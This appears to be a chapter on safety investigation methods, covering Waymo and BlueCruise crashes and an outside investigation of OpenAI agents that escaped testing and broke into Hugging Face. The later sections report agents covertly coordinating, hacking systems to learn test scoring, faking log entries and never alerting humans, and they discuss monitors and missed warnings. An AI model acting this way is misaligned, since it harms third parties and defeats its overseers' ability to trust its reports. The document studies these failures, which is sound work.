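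An HFACS analysis would start with the agent's reply and work up through the wording of the prompt, the agent's training and Waymo's staffing. About 70 remote agents are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that is too few, because Waymo did not disclose how often its cars ask for help. A CAST analysis would add the car's decision and the feedback Waymo received. Waymo certifies agents for each type of request and logs every interaction, so it should be able to show how often agents had answered this prompt wrongly and whether anyone had noticed.

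The School Bus Fleet headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) might lead a company to retrain one person, but the next car would send the same double question to someone else. The NTSB appears not to have published its final report by early December 2026.

### The BlueCruise crashes

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) reports on its completed investigation of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at night. In San Antonio on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E going about 75 mph hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a highway, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another going 72 mph in a 45-mph work zone pushed one stopped car into a second, killing the drivers of both stopped cars. In both crashes,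 neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or steered away.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | The driver did not respond because of distraction, likely by the navigation system, stemming from overreliance on the automation | The driver did not respond because of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, likely by a phone, stemming from overreliance on the automation and misuse of it |
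| Contributing factors | The automation could not detect and respond to the Honda; the Honda was in a travel lane, possibly because its driver was drunk | The driver was about 27 mph over the limit; Ford had poorly integrated its speed control with the automation |

In San Antonio, investigators first ruled out the weather, the road, the car's mechanical condition, both drivers' licences, and the Ford driver's sobriety and experience as causes. The NTSB did not interview the Ford driver, so the evidence of his experience was indirect. He had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles.

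NTSB investigators also tested an explanation that would have partly excused the Ford's driver. A witness had swerved around the Honda shortly before the crash, and if the Ford had been right behind her, its driver would have had almost no warning of the Honda. She estimated that 5 to 15 seconds passed before she saw the crash in her mirror, and the NTSB concluded that the Ford was not directly behind her. Her estimate was rough, but even at 5 seconds, the Ford would have been roughly 550 feet from the Honda when she moved aside.

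#### How the design contributed

The board blamed both drivers, then asked why an inattentive driver could keep using the system. BlueCruise warned drivers only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. The San Antonio driver took only three brief glances at the road in the last five seconds, yet the monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout. In CAST's terms, the part of the car meant to supervise the driver was getting misleading feedback.

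In Philadelphia, the monitoring system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same direction. The driver was also speeding at 72 mph, more than 20 mph over the work zone's limit but less than 20 mph over the usual limit of 55. Ford's speed-control feature let drivers set a speed up to 20 mph above the limit it detected, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it. She may not have been using the feature, or it may have missed the work zone's lower limit. The car did not record whether the feature was on or which limit it had detected.

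#### Ford's explanation

Ford explained to investigators why the cars had not braked. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is designed not to slow for vehicles it has never detected moving. At long range, the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and sudden braking could endanger the traffic behind. Ford also did not expect the current generation of automatic emergency braking to reach the confidence level needed to brake in conditions like those in the two crashes.

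False braking is dangerous. But if Ford knew the car might not stop for a stationary vehicle at highway speed, the driver's attention was the main protection left, and the system monitored it poorly. The owner's manual also did not mention the 65-mph cutoff.

#### Where the responsibility falls

The NTSB criticised federal regulators in its findings, though it did not name them in either probable cause. NHTSA had missed a legal deadline for requiring technology that detects impaired drivers. The NTSB (2026) also blamed a lack of federal performance standards for drivers being able to switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise hands-free.

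The six new recommendations assign responsibility differently from the probable causes. Three went to NHTSA, two to Ford, one to the Department of Transportation and none to drivers. They include better driver monitoring, tighter limits on speeding and the recording of automation data. This allocation is sensible because Ford can change how its cars respond to inattentive drivers, whereas the board can't make every driver pay attention.

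### Causes of an AI agent's failure

Ezell and colleagues apply the same thinking to AI agents. In their framework, a cognitive error is the most immediate cause of an incident, but system and contextual factors give rise to that error, so finding that "the agent misunderstood" doesn't complete the investigation.

System factors include training, standing instructions and scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its tools. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company attributed this to a change in Grok's standing instructions, so retraining the model would have been the wrong repair.

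Contextual factors lie outside the agent. A user may give vague instructions, a tool may give the agent more access than it needs, or a web page may contain hidden commands. In one example, a customer-service agent gives generic advice because a request limit sometimes stops it from looking up a customer's orders. The fault is in the agent's access to the tool, even though the agent appears careless.

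The table applies their four kinds of cognitive error to the wholesaler's agent.

| Kind of error | What might have happened | A test that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent overlooked a line in the email limiting who could use the password | Move the line to the top of the email |
| Understanding | It took the email as permission to log in | State plainly that the password is for someone else |
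| Decision-making | It registered the limit but put finishing the task first | Offer an easy, permitted way to get the delivery list |
| Action | It meant to open a public page but submitted the saved login | Compare its written plan with its tool calls |

"Cognitive" refers here only to observable behaviour, so "the agent ignored the limit" should mean that the agent's input included the limit and its actions broke it. The phrase does not imply that the agent noticed the limit and dismissed it.

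The categories can overlap. Ezell and colleagues advise investigators to put a factor in whichever category best helps them find a remedy. Hidden commands on a web page are a contextual factor, and the agent's failure to filter them is a system factor. The deployer could block the page while the developer improves the filter.

### When several explanations fit the same log

Suppose the wholesaler's agent wrote "I need the delivery list to check this invoice" just before it logged in. Its training may have rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, or the agent may have treated the email as permission, and either could lead it to write that sentence. If the first explanation would produce such a log nine times in ten and the second six times in ten, an investigator who began by thinking them equally likely would favor the first by only three to two after reading the log.

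Investigators learn more from a test for which the explanations predict different results. They could replay the task many times with a clear note in the email forbidding anyone else to use the password. The logins should become much rarer if the agent had misread the email as permission, but many should continue if it was putting the task ahead of its limits.

With white-box access, researchers can also look inside the model, but the available methods give indications rather than proof:

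- Heat maps mark the parts of an image that seem to have influenced a model's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues scrambled models' weights and found that some methods still produced nearly the same maps. Those maps could not have been explaining what the models had learned.
- Probes are small programs trained to detect whether a model's internal signals contain a piece of information, such as whether a stop arm is out. A probe may find the information even if the model never used it.
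- Interventions change an internal signal and run the model again. If the action changes, the signal mattered under those conditions. If it doesn't, another part of the model may have compensated.

Tracing a whole decision is harder still. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers reported that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Newer methods may do better, but an investigator should treat an internal result as a lead and check whether it predicts the model's behaviour in new tests.

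### Grading a finding

A finding should come with a grade for how well the evidence supports it. The NTSB does this partly through its wording. It "determined" the probable causes, described the distractions as "likely", and wrote that the Honda "may have been" in the road because of its driver's impairment. The suggested scale below makes such grades explicit.

| Grade | What the evidence must show | Example |
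|---|---|---|
| Established | A reliable record shows it directly, and no credible evidence contradicts it | The Waymo car passed the bus while the stop arms were out |
| Probable | The evidence clearly favours it over every alternative that investigators tested | The navigation system distracted the San Antonio driver |
| Possible | It fits the evidence, but so does at least one alternative | Alcohol was the reason the Honda had stopped |
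| Undetermined | Too little evidence exists to choose | Why the agent in Michigan replied "No" |
| Ruled out | The evidence contradicts it | Bad weather contributed to the San Antonio crash |

The San Antonio driver's distraction is described as "probable" because his own account matches the car's data. The car recorded him looking towards the screen, and he told police and Ford that he had often glanced at it for directions to a charging station.

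Investigators who use words such as "likely" should define them. The UN's climate panel uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, while American intelligence analysts use it for 55% to 80%. Investigators should also say what evidence would change their judgment. In Austin, a replay in which the car drove off even after a "Yes" would weaken the claim that the wrong answer caused the passing.

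A chain of causes is less certain than its individual links. If an explanation needs four independent links and each is 80% likely, the whole explanation is only about 41% likely (0.8 to the power of 4). A report should therefore state how likely the whole explanation is, as well as how likely each link is.

Investigators who are unsure of the chain of causes can still make a good recommendation if the remedy would work under every remaining explanation. For example, keeping a Waymo car stopped while its cameras detect an extended stop arm would help whether the remote agent's answer or the older defect had made the car move. It would not help if the cameras had missed the stop arm, so investigators should check the car's perception record before relying on that remedy.

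## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation left their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. About six weeks later, outside investigators published a 91-page account of the agents' behavior. No law required OpenAI to give them access, so the two sides had to negotiate terms that a statute would normally set, such as which dates the investigators could examine and who could edit the report.

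OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour and publish their terms of work and findings. It isn't clear who first suggested the assessment. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI brought them into its ongoing investigation, so OpenAI could presumably have kept them out.

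### The terms

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate. Six closely matched questions METR had already published for investigations of this kind. Those six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together.

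OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The question was reasonable and the answer was useful, but it was also the question most likely to shift some blame away from OpenAI's models. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, which pushes agents to look for ways to cheat.

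OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. It explained that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal services on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on 13 July. This period left out the agents' unauthorised communication during training, which had begun in May, and an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

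The agreement also excluded questions about how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the company had investigated the incident, how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could therefore study what the agents did, but not why OpenAI failed to stop them. By contrast, after the fatal Tempe crash in 2018, the NTSB examined the developer's safety culture and its supervision of the test driver.

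OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a high-level description of the scope and terms. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They took no payment, but used an estimated $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models.

### From two days to six

The original plan was for a single two-day visit. OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice, and the evidence grew each time.

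| Visit | Activity logs available | Entries from the agents' message board | State of the investigation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, later about 280 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | A draft with no confident conclusions |
| 5 to 6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | A fuller draft, but most of the attackers' activity was missing from the logs |
| 15 to 16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Nearly complete evidence for the main period |

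After the first visit, the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data. They also offered to proceed without the data if the report described the gap, and OpenAI chose this faster option.

The investigators then checked how complete the logs were. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the logs covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then collected a much larger set of logs.

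The extra evidence changed the account. Greenblatt later wrote that their understanding of the overall event had "shifted greatly" during the last visit, according to Jackson and Ford's (2026) article for the news site Transformer, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public report would have been much less reliable. Other investigators should run the same kind of check on the first day, because a company can honestly hand over logs without knowing how much is missing.

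The investigators repeated the check on the final set and traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the logs, and 93 to the exact action. They estimate that the logs captured a little over 90% of the board's activity from 7 to 13 July.

### What they could not see

The investigators spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers and could request more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model, and said its own researchers could not use it either. Restricting access was sensible and preserved the model as evidence, but it prevented anyone from replaying the agents' runs.

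The investigators saw only one log from before 6 July, when OpenAI rebuilt the affected service. The rebuild wiped the message board that agents had been using until then. OpenAI says in its technical report that it preserved the old service's storage, so the earlier messages may still exist. They would be a good place for another investigator to start.

The surviving message board is also imperfect evidence, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the systems that held it. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw an attempt succeed, and they thought serious alteration unlikely. A copy made a week earlier, with a hash, would have settled whether the agents had altered the board.

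OpenAI removed some figures and technical details from the public report to protect its intellectual property. It also limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version. The investigators paraphrased some of the omitted quotations and marked each paraphrase. They state on the first page that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions.

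### What the agents did

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Taking part was therefore normal in this group, and a search for a few faulty agents would have missed the problem.

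The figure of 1,200 is more certain than the 700. It is close to the 1,196 logs that a simple text search identified, so it depends little on anyone's judgement. The 700 is the number of agents that an AI model classified as having taken part, based on the logs.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had said in July that they broke in to get the test's solutions. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed that a grader would read their logs and reject any answer they had reached by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader. Hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

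The imagined grader is also why agents tampered with their logs. Their written reasoning was about fooling the automated grader and hardly ever about fooling people. At least 96 logs, about 7% of the total, contained a faked action or result. The investigators found only fakes that were small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler ones. No agent tried to alert a human to what was happening, and only three to six considered it.

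### The warnings OpenAI missed

The information about OpenAI's missed warnings comes from OpenAI, because the agreement for the outside investigation excluded the company's own conduct. Jackson and Ford mistakenly list the warnings among the details from that investigation. No outside investigator has published a check of the following sequence.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
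|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents using a message board during the same kind of test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken control of an internal service, after agents' heavy use had knocked it out | They closed the known flaw, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
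| 19 July | Another alert, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended | They began stopping the tests, and linked the alert to Hugging Face the next day |

The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge on 5 July, who were deciding whether to restart, did not. The leaders treated the problem as a security flaw and fixed it. By 8 July the agents had found another way out, so the fix had not changed their behaviour.

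OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that judge its response slightly differently. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have", which accepts more responsibility. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes further than either account, since an earlier response might not have been a better one. The response on 5 July came before the attack and did not prevent it.

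OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour after the breach, so the result probably overstates how well they would have worked at the time. The monitors did not cover these tests in July.

OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its public model at the time, uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts must pause the activity unless they show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also clarified who must respond and who can stop a run, which addresses the failure in June more directly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported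 that OpenAI was also delaying the release of its next model, Astra, while it re-evaluated its safety practices.

### Reading the evidence with the subject's own model

The investigators could not have read all the logs themselves. Many of the roughly 1,300 logs ran to millions of tokens, and a token is about three quarters of a word. Even if the logs averaged two million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them all.

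The investigators gave most of the log reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of the model searched every log for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or tampering with records, and rated what they found from 1 to 5. Other copies read the most striking examples and a random selection, then wrote summaries. The investigators checked selected passages by hand. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read much of what some of the searches found.

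This work used most of the $400,000 in credits. At the same rates, a public board that handled seven such cases a year would need about $2.8 million for the reading alone. OpenAI also controlled how fast the investigators could work. Over the three visits, it raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. This helped them greatly, but a less willing company could easily slow an investigation by keeping the limit low.

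*OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that relying on AI to investigate could weaken the investigation.

The simplest problem was ordinary error. One copy of the model missed a large amount of data while making a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of logs. An early search for deception missed actions that agents had faked in their logs. The investigators discovered the fakes only on their third visit, through follow-up analysis. They then added a search specifically for tampering, which also missed some cases.

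The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding label. The copy of the model that described this did not make clear that the act was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the concern because other agents had approved the change, so a second review by the same model may repeat the same bias.

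The worst possibility is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped the investigators examine the evidence, lied to them. About 5% of the agents involved ran on the same model, which gave it a conflict of interest however honest it seemed. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies but are not confident that they would have detected them. They also worry that reading thousands of messages between cooperating agents might make the model more inclined to cooperate with those agents, though there is no evidence that this happened.

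#### Checks

The most convincing checks did not rely on the model's opinion. Tracing random messages to their authors gave a result that OpenAI could repeat on a larger sample. The investigators also had to reconstruct the time of each action. To test their method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them from the surrounding ones. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true times. OpenAI then supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates matched these to within a few minutes.

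No comparable test measured how often the model missed deception or misjudged an agent's motives. Future investigators could use at least three:

- **Read a random sample of what the model marked as clean.** If people read 100 such passages and find nothing, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the rest contain the behaviour. This would expose a careless reader, but not one that hid a handful of important passages.
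- **Plant known examples.** If investigators insert 50 invented cases of tampering into copies of the logs and the model reports 45, it probably misses about one in ten cases of that kind.
- **Use a second model from a different developer.** People can then concentrate on the passages where the two disagree.

OpenAI would probably have refused to send its logs to a competitor, but an openly available model could have run on OpenAI's own machines. Hugging Face had already used open-source models to reconstruct the attack from its side. Such a model might have been worse at analyzing the logs than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would not have been involved in the events.

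### How independent was it?

The investigation did badly on the tests of independence set out earlier.

| Question | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and can dismiss? | OpenAI brought the investigators in and decided whether to invite them back | Fails |
| Who pays? | OpenAI paid no fee but gave about $400,000 in credits | Partly fails |
| Who sets the scope? | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed on the questions | Fails |
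| Who controls publication? | OpenAI could cut any non-public information, but the investigators could state whether the cuts mattered | Fails, with a safeguard |
| Past ties? | METR discloses that its staff have social ties to people at AI companies | Unclear |
| Future ties? | METR depends on companies to invite it into later investigations | Partly fails |
| Own tools and staff? | The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices, with its data and its model | Fails |

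The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating the cuts, but they stand by their conclusions.

Pressure of this kind is more likely to have softened the wording than to have changed the numbers, because OpenAI was publishing its own report on the same day, the investigators had not seen it, and a large disagreement would have embarrassed both sides. The two reports agree on the main facts, but they rely on mostly the same data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Hugging Face's own records are more valuable evidence, and they match the logs in showing that it shut the agents out on 13 July.

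### The criticism, and the case for the investigation

Jackson and Ford praise the investigators and credit OpenAI for inviting them. But they complain that the only independent examination of such a serious event was done by three people in six days, and that OpenAI chose the dates and the evidence. The investigators spent a combined 18 working days on site, plus time drafting elsewhere. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, which did not concern an accident, took about 135 working days. Jackson and Ford accept that OpenAI may have had good reasons for its limits, but they object to OpenAI being the one to set them.

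GovAI made a similar point about the limited scope. One question the agreement excluded was whether OpenAI's case belonged to a wider pattern, and that question soon became more pressing. Axios noted that Anthropic and Meta had both disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

The main defence of the voluntary investigation is that the law would have produced much less. California did not treat the break-in as reportable, neither California nor EU law required an independent investigation, and OpenAI's filing with the EU is not public. The investigation produced a detailed public account 28 days after the agreement, while the NTSB often takes a year or more to complete a report. The account corrected OpenAI's first explanation and included a long list of the investigators' own weaknesses.

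This defence succeeds against existing laws but not against the law that critics want, because a statutory investigator could have asked why staff let the test continue on 27 June and interviewed the people who made that decision. The voluntary report provides good evidence about how the agents behaved but almost none about whether OpenAI managed them responsibly. Jackson and Ford report that Cotra herself said the public shouldn't have to rely on companies volunteering to bring in investigators or share data.

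### What fuller access would have changed

The day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR described what an investigation like this needs. The main requirements, according to The Decoder, are that investigators can run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, see complete logs or the environments needed to reconstruct events, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a deeper inquiry, METR suggested retraining a model without parts of its data to see whether the behaviour changed.

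The outside investigators got the interviews and, eventually, most of the logs for one week. They could not run the main model or search the training records, the two kinds of access that mattered most for finding the cause. OpenAI believes that the agents' unauthorised communication grew out of training that taught models to work together, and it found that severe cases became more common over one training run. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing the systems around them. These explanations are plausible, but outsiders can't test them without the training records or saved copies of the model from different stages of training.

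Investigators could give each saved copy of the model the same impossible task a few hundred times, in a sealed environment with a message board, and record how often it joined in. If the rate rose sharply after the training in teamwork, OpenAI's explanation would look much stronger. If the earliest copies already joined in, the company would need another explanation, and its planned changes to that training might not help.

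When investigators get access matters as much as how much they can see. The investigators received nearly complete logs 17 days after reaching their agreement, and only after they had proved that the earlier sets were inadequate. An evaluator with standing access to a developer's internal logs and saved models could have started with the full record. It could also have been reading the logs in late May, when the first agents escaped, and might have recognised a pattern that each of OpenAI's teams saw only in part.

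Standing access would let more people reach dangerous models and valuable secrets, and an evaluator who spends years inside a company may come to see events as its staff do. It also might not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI's own employees noticed the agents' behaviour three times before the attack and the tests still went ahead. An outside evaluator who noticed the behaviour in May would have needed a named person at OpenAI with the authority to stop the test, and permission to warn someone outside the company if that person did nothing.

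## How findings change certification and deployment

Safety investigators can rarely order a change, so their findings prevent accidents only if someone else acts on them. An investigator sends a recommendation to a named recipient, who replies and then adopts or refuses it. Adopting it means changing a design, procedure or rule, and someone should then check that the change works.

Sometimes the whole process succeeds, though slowly. In 2022 a floatplane crashed off Washington State after part of its pitch control unscrewed in flight, killing all ten people on board. The NTSB sent recommendations to the FAA, Canada's regulator and the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada. According to the NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*, the board decided that the manufacturer had dealt with the problem and closed three of the recommendations in April 2026, more than two years after issuing them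 in 2023.

### Replies and closing categories

The NTSB sent its recommendations on the BlueCruise crashes on 14 April 2026, two weeks after the report. It asked each recipient to reply within 90 days, by 13 July, describing what it had done or intended to do. This was only a request for Ford, but federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer within 90 days, state whether the department will adopt each recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give reasons for a refusal.

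The board makes all the replies public, and it told Ford it would treat a reply marked confidential as "nonresponsive". A company therefore can't give the board one explanation and its customers another, though a company with a real trade secret may write a vaguer reply.

While a recommendation is open, the board rates the recipient's progress as acceptable or unacceptable. It can close one in several ways:

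| Closing category | What it means |
|---|---|
| Exceeds Recommended Action | The recipient did more than the board asked |
| Acceptable Action | The recipient did what the board asked |
| Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient solved the problem in another way |
| Unacceptable Action | The recipient refused or did too little, and the board has stopped pursuing it |
| Superseded | A newer recommendation replaces it; the label also rates what the recipient had done so far |
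| Reconsidered | The recipient persuaded the board that the recommendation was mistaken or unnecessary |
| No Longer Applicable | Events overtook it, for example because the product went out of use |

The board can close a recommendation with a good rating while the danger remains. In 2020 it asked NHTSA to help develop standards for driver-monitoring systems, and then to require those systems in new cars with Level 2 automation. In March 2026 the board closed both requests as "Acceptable Action/Superseded". NHTSA still had no such requirement, so the board asked for one again (H-26-4).

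Even a fully adopted recommendation can leave older products unchanged. The board asked Ford to improve driver monitoring in its new vehicles, so cars already on the road could keep the system that investigators criticised unless Ford chose to update them too.

### Should recommendations be binding?

In 2017 the board asked for better crash data from automated cars, and nine years later it closed those requests as failures and started again. Homendy, its chair, described the general problem after the investigation of the ship that destroyed Baltimore's Key Bridge. "In order to see safety change, we need our recommendations implemented," she told reporters, according to the television station KEYT. People may die while a regulator considers a recommendation, but Congress could make the recommendations binding.

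The NTSB bases many recommendations on one or two accidents, and it doesn't have to consult everyone affected or weigh the costs as a regulator does. Requiring cars to brake for every stationary object at 75 mph might have prevented both BlueCruise crashes, but it could cause others by making cars brake unnecessarily. Someone has to look for such side effects before a proposal becomes law.

Binding force would also damage the investigations. Manufacturers would have far more reason to fight over the probable cause, and their engineers would be less open in the working groups. The board would eventually have to investigate an accident that one of its own orders had helped cause, the same conflict the FAA faced over the 737 MAX.

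These are good reasons to leave the decision to a regulator, but they don't justify letting the regulator put it off indefinitely. A 90-day deadline achieves little if the regulator can reply that it is studying the matter. Congress could instead give regulators a year to propose a rule or publish their reasons for refusing. Investigators would still have no role in enforcement, and the public would know which regulators had refused and why.

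### What a certifier can do

Regulators can act on a finding they accept in several ways, though few have the power to use all of them. One is to require a new safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

| Action | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Order a recall | Covers every affected product and puts the defect on public record | The regulator must establish a defect, and the company can contest it in court |
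| Restrict or suspend a permit | Quick, and may need only a reasonable suspicion | May stop safe operations too, and doesn't repair anything |
| Require a new safety case | Makes the developer explain why the changed system is safe | The developer writes it, so the certifier needs experts who can challenge it |
| Change the approval test | Applies to every developer | Slow, and often leaves systems that have already passed untouched |

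These actions work best together. A certifier might restrict a fleet on the day of an incident, require a new safety case before lifting the restriction, and change the approval test a year later so that other companies' vehicles don't fail the same way.

On 11 November 2026, California imposed a narrow restriction on Waymo, barring its driverless cars from freeways, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Several of the cars had entered a freeway construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody had been hurt and no car had collided with anything, so the state was acting on near misses. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year.

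The city service continued, with more than half a million rides a week. This was a sensible compromise, because stopping every ride might have reduced safety overall. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. But the cars rarely encounter closed freeways, so an average over all those miles is very weak evidence of how they behave there. A certifier that imposes a restriction like this should state from the start what evidence would end it. Otherwise the company doesn't know what to prove, and officials may lift the restriction just because time has passed.

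### How the 737 MAX changed certification

After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, findings changed the approval process as well as the aircraft. Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations because the crashes happened there. The NTSB took part on behalf of the United States, where the aircraft was designed. In September 2019, before either final report was published, it sent the FAA seven recommendations.

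Boeing's safety assessment relied on unrealistic assumptions about how pilots would react. The NTSB asked the FAA to have Boeing redo the assessment, to check other airliners for the same assumptions, and to develop better ways of testing how pilots will respond. The House committee later reported that federal guidance allowed pilots four seconds to respond to the software's nose-down commands, and that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator.

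The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, after many other countries had done so. When it lifted the order on 18 November 2020, it required the software to compare two sensors instead of relying on one, and to act only once each time they detected that the nose was too high. The software could also no longer overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls, and pilots had to train in a simulator.

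In December 2020 Congress changed the certification process through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it lets the manufacturer's own staff approve that feature. This addresses the NTSB's finding directly and applies to every manufacturer.

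Congress later softened another part of the Act, which barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Two new versions of the 737 MAX were going to miss the deadline, so Congress exempted them that month. In exchange, it required other safety features, which airlines must also add to MAX aircraft already in service.

The FAA could test the new software in simulators and in the air. Showing that the new process catches bad assumptions is much harder, because manufacturers seldom launch new airliners and crashes are rare. Even a perfect design review would also miss mistakes made in the factory. A panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024 because workers had not refitted its bolts.

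### Britain's planned link

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act would send inspectors' findings to the minister who authorises the vehicles. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally. If an inspector's report suggests that a model no longer meets that test, the minister will be able to change, suspend or withdraw its authorisation. If a weakness could affect every company's vehicles, the minister can revise the statement of safety principles, which must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

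Suppose an inspector finds that one company's cars misread police officers' hand signals. Ministers could require an update for those cars and add hand signals to the tests for all companies' cars. The in-use regulator, which monitors vehicles after authorisation and decides on sanctions, might want to know whether the company had hidden the problem. Since it can't obtain the inspector's evidence, it would have to collect the logs and interview the engineers itself.

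Ministers must also monitor how authorised vehicles perform in general and publish a yearly report, which should help show whether a change worked. Much still depends on regulations that ministers haven't yet made. Under the rules for British air accidents, the recipient of a recommendation has 90 days to say what it will do or why it will do nothing. The new regulations should include at least the same requirement.

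### Waymo's school-bus remedy

Waymo's December 2025 recall (25E084) covered 3,067 vehicles, none of which needed to visit a workshop. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports Waymo's argument that recall rules suit software poorly because companies improve it continuously. The recall gives that argument some support, since Waymo had updated every car before it filed. But the filing also committed Waymo to a public claim, which NHTSA could check, that it had fixed a specific defect in every affected car by 17 November 2025.

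In its recall query of 6 November 2026, NHTSA is examining whether Waymo's recall remedy was adequate. The query covers nearly three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). NHTSA said that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, but it kept the total confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). The agency can seek a new or wider recall if it finds the remedy inadequate, but it has not yet made that finding.

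The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. Waymo had widely deployed the faulty software in mid-September 2025, about nine weeks before it finished the update. Suppose NHTSA knew of 10 incidents in those nine weeks and 15 in the next 35 school weeks. Then 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen by about 60%. The real numbers could be better or worse, and they would need adjusting for changes in how much the cars drove. Even so, any incident after the update needs an explanation, since Waymo had said the problem was fixed.

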